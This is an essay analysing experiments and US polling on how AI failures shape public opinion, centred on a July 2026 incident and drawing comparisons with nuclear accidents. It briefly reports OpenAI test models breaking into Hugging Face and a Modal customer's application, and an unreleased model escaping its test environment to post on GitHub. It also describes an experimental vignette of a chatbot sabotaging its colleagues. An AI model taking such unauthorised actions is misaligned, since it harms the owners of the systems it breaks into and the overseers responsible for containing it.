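The best-known experiments on AI failures predate the current generation of systems. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. They took real news articles about government errors and changed only who had made the error. In one article, either "an algorithm" or "a person" working for Arkansas cut the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32, without explanation. Participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get such calculations wrong in Kentucky.

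These are some of the results, all on scales from 1 to 7. In the first four rows, a higher number means people expected more errors, and in the fifth it means they were less likely to apply.

| Question (participants) | After an AI failure | After a human failure | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next one miscalculate disability benefits? (205) | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Will the next one miscalculate social security? (300, nationally representative) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
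| Will the next one wrongly find fraud? (202 technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Will the next one miscalculate unemployment benefits? (502) | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Would you apply for disability benefits? (299, nationally representative) | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Would you trust another police department that used one? (200) | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.13 |

People expected a second algorithm to fail more than they expected a second person to. The gap was about half a point in the first three experiments and hardly differed between the general public and people who worked in technology. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference either.

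Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as much more alike than human beings. To test this, they ran a study with another 403 participants and told some of them that each state used different contractors, so the algorithms had little in common. Expected failure of the next algorithm was 4.64 in this group, compared with 5.28 without that information, and close to the 4.45 for a person. This is better evidence than the usual questionnaire about motives, because the experimenters changed the belief and the effect nearly disappeared.

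Every participant in the 13 experiments read about a failure. Without a group that read about none, the experiments can't show how far the news moved opinion, only that people who read it were more pessimistic about algorithms than about humans. Some of that difference must have existed beforehand. In the police experiment, the algorithm's job was to monitor and prevent child abuse, and many people would dislike that idea even if the software had a spotless record. Longoni and colleagues calculated that expecting another failure accounted for 0.36 points of the 1.5-point gap in trust, or about a quarter. The proportion was similar for willingness to apply for benefits. The other three-quarters may have little to do with the news.

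In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), some participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloads malicious software so that it can blame the damage for its late work. Its colleagues fall behind and get scolded. Other participants read a neutral version in which the assistant downloads ordinary software and the day passes normally. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to behave badly, and then rated others of its kind.

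The first experiment had 720 participants. In the second, with 684, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and people rated all AIs and all humans. The last column is the group's rise divided by the individual's.

| Who misbehaved | Rating of the culprit, neutral → misconduct | Rating of the group, neutral → misconduct | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants: 2.74 → 3.93 | 63% |
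| Human assistant | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants: 2.67 → 3.49 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general: 2.51 → 3.61 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general: 4.05 → 4.15 | 3% |

Reading a paragraph of fiction about one AI's misconduct worsened people's view of all AIs by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. That is a large effect for such a short text (d of about 0.8, estimated from the standard errors). This result is the most relevant to the July 2026 intrusion because the story describes software deliberately damaging computers, while most earlier experiments used a wrong calculation or a car crash.

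The evidence for the "double standard" in the title is weaker. In the first experiment, the reputation of chatbots as a group fell more than that of human assistants, but the difference could have been chance. In the second, the difference was clear, because one human's bad behavior did not hurt the reputation of humans in general. But participants already thought humans fairly likely to behave badly (4.05) and AIs much less so (2.51), so the reputation of AIs had further to fall. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, they rated AIs in general at 3.61, still better than humans. Manoli and colleagues also write that the chatbot in the first experiment lost more standing as an individual than the human assistant did, but the averages they report show the opposite.

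*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) again found, across four experiments, that people generalise from an AI's error more than from a comparable human one. Its explanation differs from the earlier one, though. Participants seemed to think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

The two explanations lead to different advice for a company after an accident. If people think all AIs are alike, its competitors should stress how different their systems are. If people think AIs never learn, the company at fault should show that it has fixed the problem. Longoni and colleagues tested another reassurance in an experiment with 304 people. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision cut the expected failure of the next algorithm from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. However, the reassurance in these experiments came from a neutral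 text, while the public would hear it from a company with a commercial interest.

### Deaths and blame

Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about a car crash. The crash was caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver, and the victim either survived or died. People blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver in both cases, and a death increased the blame. So the extra blame on the self-driving car doesn't depend on a death, though a non-fatal crash should produce less blame overall.

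In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. But they were watching their own tool fail, which is different from reading about the failure of someone else's.

How much people blame a technology for an accident is an imperfect guide to their opinion of it. Manoli and colleagues also cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, in which 513 people read about a decision by a human, an AI or a corporation that put others at risk. When harm followed, people blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer think people look for someone who can properly be held responsible, such as the human who built the system. Similarly, when a human driver and an automated system share control of a car and both make an error, people blame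 the machine less than when only the machine errs. The Uber car in Tempe had a safety driver, who may have taken some of the blame that would otherwise have gone to the technology.

People can blame a machine less for an accident and still trust all such machines less afterwards. Someone who holds OpenAI's managers responsible for what a model did may also conclude that no company can control its models. Several recent experiments measure only blame and miss this loss of trust, so they will be more useful to courts than to anyone trying to predict a poll. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors judge the fault of a victim, an AI's user and the company that deployed the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rate from 0 to 100 how far a user and an AI each caused the hacking of a bank account. *Understanding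 Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a trial with 6,200 participants that finished in March 2026, concerns fault and damages for self-driving cars.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked how safe a self-driving car has to be before people will ride in one. Their participants wanted it to be much safer than the average human driver, partly because most people believe they drive better than average. Under that standard, a company could halve road deaths and people could still see each crash as proof of failure.

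### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all of these experiments end within minutes of participants seeing the story. Manoli and colleagues list a follow-up weeks or months later as future work. The best evidence on how long changes in opinion last comes from research on political persuasion rather than accidents.

Gerber and colleagues (2011) worked with the campaign of a candidate for governor of Texas. They randomized the start date and amount of television advertising in each area and tracked voters' opinions with a daily poll. The advertisements increased support for the candidate, but the effect faded within about a week. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion articles, surveyed them again later and found that the effects on their opinions lasted for weeks.

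"About a week" and "weeks" aren't half-lives, but they can be turned into rough ones. If "faded" means that less than a tenth was left after seven days, the half-life of the advertising was about two days at most. For the articles, suppose that half the effect was left after 30 days. The half-life formula then gives these shares of the original effect:

| Time since exposure | Television advertising (half-life 2 days) | Opinion article (half-life 30 days) |
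|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 71% | 98% |
| 3 days | 35% | 93% |
| 1 week | 9% | 85% |
| 2 weeks | 1% | 72% |
| 30 days | 0% | 50% |

The formula assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, which may be wrong for both accidents and opinion articles. Support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island recovered half its loss within six months and then stopped recovering. If the effect of opinion articles fades the same way, some of it could be permanent.

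The most likely reason for the difference is that an article can supply facts and arguments new to the reader, on a subject they had barely considered, while an advertisement for a politician most voters already know mainly reminds them of a few good things, which they then forget. The setting also matters, because a campaign's opponents answer back, while nobody sent the article's readers a rebuttal. And people who answer the same question twice may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make the articles' effects look more durable than they are. A daily poll that mostly reaches new people doesn't have this problem.

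News of an accident could act like an article or like an advertisement. For Americans in 2016 who had never heard of self-driving cars, the first fatal Tesla crash on Autopilot was new information, so its effect should have lasted, as an article's does. A fifth story about a stalled robotaxi is more like an advertisement, because it reminds viewers of something they already think. This fits Slovic's view of accidents as signals. It also implies that the effect of a second, similar accident should fade sooner, but the polls in the earlier sections were too infrequent to check this.

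Repetition can make up for fast fading. Suppose each day's coverage moves opinion by one point, and that each point then fades with a half-life of h days. After k days of coverage the total is

total = (1 − 2^(−k/h)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/h))

If each report initially moves opinion by one point, two weeks of daily coverage produce a shift of 3.4 points when a report's effect has a half-life of two days, and 12 points when the half-life is 30 days. The second figure is too high, since people get used to a story and the fourteenth report won't move them as much as the first. But a shift can last for months after a real accident, even if the effect of any one report is gone in days, because the reports keep coming, as they did after Fukushima. The shift starts to fade properly only when they stop.

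### From readers to the public

An experiment measures the reaction among people who hear of an accident. The effect on the public also depends on how many do:

shift = share who hear × effect on those who hear × share of the effect still left

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people read about an invented accident in which an AI system deletes a hospital's records but no patient dies. Another 1,000 read an unrelated text. In the first group, 62% want the government to license AI companies, compared with 50% in the second. The effect is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four.

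If 30% of the public hears of the accident, the shift is 0.30 × 12, or 3.6 points. If the first poll comes a month later and the effect has a half-life of two months, roughly that of German worry after Fukushima, 71% of the effect remains and the poll should show a rise of 2.5 points. That is about half the smallest change that two ordinary polls of 1,000 people can distinguish from chance. A journalist would report that the accident had made no difference, although it had changed the minds of about one in eight people who knew about it. For the same poll to show a six-point shift, 71% of the public would have had to hear of the accident.

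Even 2.5 points is probably generous, because hearing of an accident is seldom the same as reading a paragraph about it. If only 10% of the public reads a proper account, and another 20% sees a headline that has a third of the effect, the first shift is

(0.10 × 12) + (0.20 × 4) = 2.0 points

and 1.4 points are left after a month. The people who hear may also be unlike the people in the experiment. Those who follow technology news have often made up their minds already, and an accident that reaches only them will move opinion by less than the calculation suggests. One that breaks through to people who had never thought about the subject could move it by more.

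Dividing the overall fall in support by the share of people who had heard of an event gives a rough estimate of the fall among those people, provided that nobody else changed their mind. Support for building nuclear plants fell 11 points after Three Mile Island, which 96% of Americans had heard of, so the estimated fall among them is about 11.5 points. Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell 15 points around the pause of April 2021, which 66% of adults in a separate survey had heard of. That suggests a fall of about 23 points among those who knew, twice the figure for Three Mile Island. The overall falls differ less because fewer people had heard of the vaccine pause.

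Most people probably don't hear about most AI incidents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most focus group members that August had not heard of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The story had a "sizable persuasive effect" on them, though they were not randomly assigned to hear it.

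## AI: polls before and after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In experiments, people think worse of other AIs after reading about one AI's misconduct. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a chance to see whether this also happens outside experiments, because several organisations had polled Americans about AI in the months before.

Between 9 and 13 July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. The intrusion hurt nobody, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were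 its own, and published a full report on 26 August.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that OpenAI had described another incident the day before. An unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub, and OpenAI paused it. The two announcements came so close together that no poll can separate their effects.

### Opinion before July

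Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Both equally (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
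| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The share who were more concerned rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the December survey, and over the next few months millions of people tried a chatbot or read about one. No accident explains the jump, and neither does Pew's change of wording, which came between the first two surveys, when the share barely moved. The arrival of a product therefore moved American opinion further than Three Mile Island did (11 points), and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023.

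Opinion kept moving after 2023 in some other poll series. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), though no single accident explains the rise. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share who chose harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell seven points, from 18% to 11%, and the share who expected more good fell four points.

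Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University moved the other way for a time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share who think AI does more harm than good at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Respondents can also answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. In 2025, Gallup's figures suggested that Americans were warming to AI, while YouGov's suggested the opposite.

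Fear of job losses was mostly rising too. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 56% to 70% in under a year in Quinnipiac's. CBS News (2026) put the share at 65% in May. Among workers YouGov asked only about their own industry, the share fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

The closest poll results before the intrusion are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 people answered both surveys.

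| Annenberg panel | February–March (%) | June–July (%) | Average change in each person's answer (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42 | 39 | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 | 68 | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49 | 61 | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, rose by about 12 points in four months without an accident, while people's general view of AI did not change. A specific fear can therefore grow quickly without an incident, and any specific fear that was higher in September than in the spring may have grown for reasons other than the July intrusion.

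Annenberg's second wave ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and two days before OpenAI took responsibility. Some of the 668 people who answered between 7 and 19 July could have read about it, but the story had not yet reached the general news, so the wave is an unusually recent baseline. If Annenberg questions the same people again, the comparison will be better than any available now, though it will also reflect the effects of other events since July.

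### Harm and good, March to September

Quinnipiac has the best matched pair of polls. It repeated its question about day-to-day life in a poll released on 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good (%) | 44 | 55 | 53 |
| More good than harm (%) | 38 | 34 | 34 |
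| No opinion (%) | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| More harm, among those with an opinion (%) | 54 | 62 | 61 |

The share who expect harm fell by two points between the polls, so opinion of AI was, if anything, slightly better after the intrusion. With 1,500 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.6 points after weighting, which puts the true change between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three.

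Expectations of harm had been rising by about a point a month before the intrusion, and at that pace they would have reached 61% by September. The actual figure was eight points lower, but it is implausible that the intrusion improved AI's reputation. More likely, the rise had levelled off by spring, as concern in Pew's series did in 2023. Extending a trend from two polls gives only weak evidence of the intrusion's effect in either direction.

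Quinnipiac's September poll also came about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If a jump in worry halved every two months, roughly the rate in Germany after Fukushima, less than half of it would have remained by then. At that rate, a jump would have had to reach about ten points in late July to stand out in the September figures. Unless opinion was otherwise improving, those figures rule out a lasting rise of more than about three points, but not a six-point jump, the size of the American shift after Fukushima, that faded over the summer.

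### "Too fast"

Pollsters have also asked repeatedly whether AI is developing too quickly, but the results come from four organisations with five wordings.

The earliest reading of 2026 is from a Fox News survey, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) followed in February. Two more readings come from YouGov's polls for *The Economist*, and their questions differed slightly. The only reading after the intrusion, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), is from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research institute NORC.

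| Poll in 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Unsure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71 | | 2 | |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| **AP-NORC, 24–28 September** | 64 | about 25 | 8 | about 3 |

After the intrusion, the share who think AI is moving too fast was up five points, up one, down one or down seven, depending on the baseline. The two YouGov readings differ by six points, though they were three weeks apart with no accident between them.

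Among people who gave a view, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll, 74% in YouGov's second and 66% in AP-NORC's, which would be a nine-point fall since February. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Some of them would probably have said "about right" if they had to choose, and that alone could account for much of the difference.

A differently worded question can also produce a much larger number. In September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do next. 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety and 47% chose to slow down, so 77% favored a slower pace, compared with AP-NORC's 64% the same month. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that only a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That result measured expectations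 rather than preferences, so comparing it with September's can't show whether opinion shifted.

These polls give no evidence that the intrusion made more people want AI to slow down. Most people already wanted this before the intrusion. The polls also differ too much from one another to reveal a change of less than five or ten points.

### Fear of AI acting on its own

In the intrusion, AI models did harm that no human had told them to do. A person could be alarmed by that and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work, so answers to poll questions about loss of control should change more than answers to questions about AI in general.

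CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found the same month that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported similar figures. These figures show a change in opinion only when compared with earlier answers to the same questions.

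Other pollsters' results are not a direct substitute for the missing answer, because their questions were different. In March, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology of some kind would end the human race, in a YouGov survey that did not single out AI. In a poll by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

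| Poll in 2026 | What people were agreeing to | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | if anybody builds a superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die | 22 |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | AI is likely to cause extinction | about 25 |
| Quinnipiac, September | concerned that future AI could potentially threaten survival | 73 |

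The apparent rise in fear of extinction over the summer, from 22% to 73%, must come almost entirely from the wording of the questions. The May statement, which YouGov adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, flatly predicts that everyone will die. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that "could potentially" be a threat, and a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly say they are concerned.

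YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 respondents were very or somewhat concerned, including 19% who were very concerned (YouGov (2023)). The share was 43% that November, according to a second poll by YouGov (2023), then 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 was about the size of the margin of error and again came without an accident.

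For September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about 30% of adults and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among them adds just under six points to the national figure. That is a real change, but it took place over about three years, and a comparison starting in 2023 misses the dip in early 2025.

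Anger shows a similar pattern. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). This is one of the few readings from the weeks just after the intrusion, but the baseline is more than a year and a half old. If anger grew steadily, it rose by about half a point a month, and only about a point of the increase has come since July. Worry probably changed little. Half of the Rutgers respondents said they were worried, and in a spring YouGov poll (2026) that let respondents choose as many feelings as they liked, 47% said they were concerned.

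The strongest claim of a recent change in opinion is the headline of a YouGov article, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The article describes a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the three groups were the same size, that would be about 42% of Americans. Concern may well have risen quickly that month, but the poll started two months after the intrusion and at the end of a week of public warnings about AI. Judging by the timing, the warnings are at least as likely a cause as the intrusion.

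### Was there any room left?

One explanation for the flat general answers is a ceiling effect: people were already so negative that an accident could hardly make them more so. The size of such an effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an accident multiplies the odds of a negative answer by k. If p is the share who gave that answer before, the share afterwards is

new share = kp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

With k = 1.5, a share of 50% rises to 60%. Quinnipiac's 55% would also rise by about ten points, to about 65%, so a ceiling effect would have hidden almost none of the change. The ceiling effect is larger for answers that nearly everyone already gives. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the same accident would raise that share by seven points. It would raise agreement that the country should have guardrails for AI, which stood at 91%, by only three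 points.

Answers to Annenberg's data-centre question show that opposition at about the level Quinnipiac found, 55%, can still rise. In the spring, 57% of Democrats and 58% of adults under thirty opposed a data centre in their area, and by July opposition had risen 12 points in both groups. The ceiling also doesn't explain who changed their mind about extinction, since liberals and conservatives started almost level in 2023 and only liberals moved.

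### Had people heard?

Low awareness is a better explanation. Three-quarters of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that doesn't mean they followed one incident at a company most people don't know. Television and business news did cover the story. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites CNBC and the television station ABC7, which reported in its headline that OpenAI had admitted its technology "acted on its own". The article also quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, who thought OpenAI's statement was more an advertisement for its models than an apology. Readers who agreed with him could have been more worried about OpenAI's marketing than about AI.

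The direct evidence on awareness comes from focus groups held by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants listened to messages arguing for safety rules on AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

To make catastrophic risks believable, the July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August more was known about the intrusion, and Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them. Several mentioned science fiction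 films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The two rounds are the closest thing to an experiment on the intrusion, but a weak one. Participants were not randomly assigned to a round, and Engagious made other changes between the rounds. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could have made the rest of the message more persuasive. Participants also heard about jobs, children and privacy before they heard about the intrusion, so they were already worried. The firm's aim was to find the most persuasive case for regulation, not to measure public opinion.

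The groups were also small. If 30 of 40 randomly sampled people had never heard of the intrusion, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and these participants were not a random sample. The finding that most had not heard of it is therefore believable but imprecise. It still matters for the polls, because a story few people have heard can barely move a national figure.

Low awareness explains the August results better than those from late September. By then the press was full of warnings about AI, and Quinnipiac opened its release by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". More people must have come across the idea of an AI out of control, even if they could not name Hugging Face, but expectations of harm in daily life hadn't risen.

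### What the questions asked about

The wording of the question probably explains the rest. Quinnipiac asks about people's own day-to-day lives, and a break-in at a company that serves software developers has no obvious effect on those. Someone could read OpenAI's report, conclude that AI may one day endanger everybody, and still expect it to help with everyday tasks in the near future.

People also tend to be more optimistic about themselves than about the country. In YouGov's late May poll, 41% expected AI to be bad for the economy and 17% expected it to be good, while 35% expected a negative impact on their own lives and 37% a positive one. Questions about personal life are therefore likely to understate a reaction to an accident that happened to somebody else.

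Pew's question has a different weakness. People who are both excited and concerned can keep choosing its middle answer as their concern grows, as long as their excitement grows too. In Gallup's version, more than half the public chooses the middle answer.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. There is no figure from before July to compare these with, so it is unclear whether, or by how much, the intrusion increased concern about autonomous agents.

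### Liberals and conservatives

Eiser's study of supporters and opponents of nuclear power after Chernobyl showed that an average can hide movement in opposite directions, and something similar may have happened with AI. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 76% and 54% said so in AP-NORC's poll. The totals were almost the same, at 65% and 64%, but the gap between the parties grew from five points to 22.

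Some of that comes from differences between the pollsters, but it agrees with YouGov's extinction question, on which the two sides were level in 2023 and 17 points apart by September 2026. In late 2024, Rutgers found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, and reports that attitudes have since shifted along party lines.

The intrusion is an unlikely cause of the split in the polls, where liberals grew more afraid and conservatives did not. When Engagious told participants about the intrusion, conservatives were as open to the story as liberals. Warnings from company leaders had swayed only liberals, and the leaders had been giving such warnings for years before July, so these seem a more likely cause.

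Party loyalty could also explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Only 31% of Americans approve of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Labow, and people who dislike a president often come to dislike what he promotes. Some of the gap existed before the intrusion. In Annenberg's spring wave, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference of 24 points.

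### What else happened that summer

Between Quinnipiac's polls in March and September, Americans had many reasons to change their minds about AI that were unrelated to Hugging Face. Expectations of job losses had been growing for at least a year. Opposition to data centres jumped in the months before July, and in the polling in RealClearPolling's article, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest worry about data centres, while 21% named job losses. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in the spring. Congressional elections were due in November, and politicians in both parties had begun to talk about AI.

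Of the other possible causes, the mid-September warnings are the hardest to rule out. In Britain, where the intrusion had no particular connection, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its poll to "a series of warnings" that week. The Express Tribune described its American figures in the same way. The CBS, Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results all came out that week or in the next three weeks. A poll from early August would have measured the intrusion's effect before the warnings began, but among the surveys with a published trend, only the Rutgers one was collecting responses in August.

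Even with perfect polls, it would be unclear what to count as the intrusion's effect, because the warnings were not independent of it. In its August report, OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and anyone warning about rogue agents in September could cite it as a real case. After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power dipped further when the Kemeny Commission published its report than it had in Harris's first poll after the accident. If the intrusion led to the warnings and the warnings raised fear, then some of the rise in fear is due to the intrusion, even among people who never heard of it.

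For that reason, present evidence does not show that the intrusion caused the rise in anger since 2024, liberals' growing fear of extinction, the wider gap between the parties, or the high levels of concern that Quinnipiac and CBS found in September. Nor does the two-point fall on Quinnipiac's harm question prove that the intrusion had no effect. Pew's two most recent surveys were both in June. If its next is in June 2027, eleven months after OpenAI's announcement, a jump with a half-life of two months will have shrunk to about 2% of its original size, and one with a half-life of six months to a little over a quarter.

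## What governments did after accidents

Within four days of the Fukushima accident, Germany's government ordered its oldest reactors to shut, before pollsters could tell whether German opinion had changed permanently. Britain's government kept its plans for new reactors. Political scientists have tried since the 1980s to explain why only some accidents lead to new rules. Their best-known theories give more weight to how much attention officials pay to a problem than to changes in public opinion.

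### Focusing events and policy windows

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argued that governments act on a subject when, at the same time, officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political climate favours action. He called this a *policy window*. Advocates often hold a proposal for years until a problem arises that they can attach it to. Windows usually close quickly because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, news coverage shifts to other subjects, or nobody had a proposal to offer.

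Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which can create opportunities for policy change. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, known to the public and officials at almost the same time, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. Near misses and non-fatal accidents can therefore qualify. Birkland measured attention by counting hearings and testimony in Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Events mattered most where organised groups were ready to use them, while groups content with the existing rules tried to play them down.

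A made-up example shows why a few months of attention can do more than a lasting change of opinion. Suppose that in any month

chance of new rules = A × P × W

where A is the chance that officials are paying attention, P the chance that a workable proposal is ready, and W the chance that the people in power are willing to pass it. With A = 0.1, P = 0.5 and W = 0.2, the chance is 1% a month, or 11% over a year.

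If an accident holds officials' full attention for three months and attention then falls back to 0.1, the chance over the year rises to 33%. If an accident doesn't change attention but permanently shifts opinion, raising W from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance is only 17%. In the first case, having a proposal ready from the start would raise the chance to 57%. In real governments, the three chances rise together, because frightened voters make leaders more willing and attention prompts proposals.

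### Three Mile Island

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission on 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. Harris's first poll that month still found more Americans for new nuclear plants than against them, so Carter was not responding to a majority against nuclear power. Public alarm is a better explanation, since nearly everyone had heard of the accident and households near the plant had fled.

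After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant another until February 1980. The pause was in line with public opinion, since two-thirds of Americans wanted plants to cut back until stricter rules were in force. But the NRC also had its own reason to pause, because its staff had to find out what had gone wrong and whether other plants had the same weakness. It resumed licensing before support in the Cambridge polls had returned to its level from just before the accident.

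The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October. Its members discussed a halt to new construction but could not agree on one. They proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept five commissioners but gave the chairman more power. Over the following year the NRC rewrote its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares them with one another. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's later book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' motive, which was that an accident at one utility could shut down everybody's reactors. They were responding to what the public and the government might do after a second accident, which polls in 1979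 could not measure.

Utilities in the United States had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for the end of reactor building there. They ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and building costs and interest rates were rising. A loss of public support cannot explain the drop in orders, because most Americans still wanted more plants in 1975. The new rules after the accident added to the cost of plants already under construction, and utilities cancelled many of those in the following years.

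### Germany and Britain in 2011

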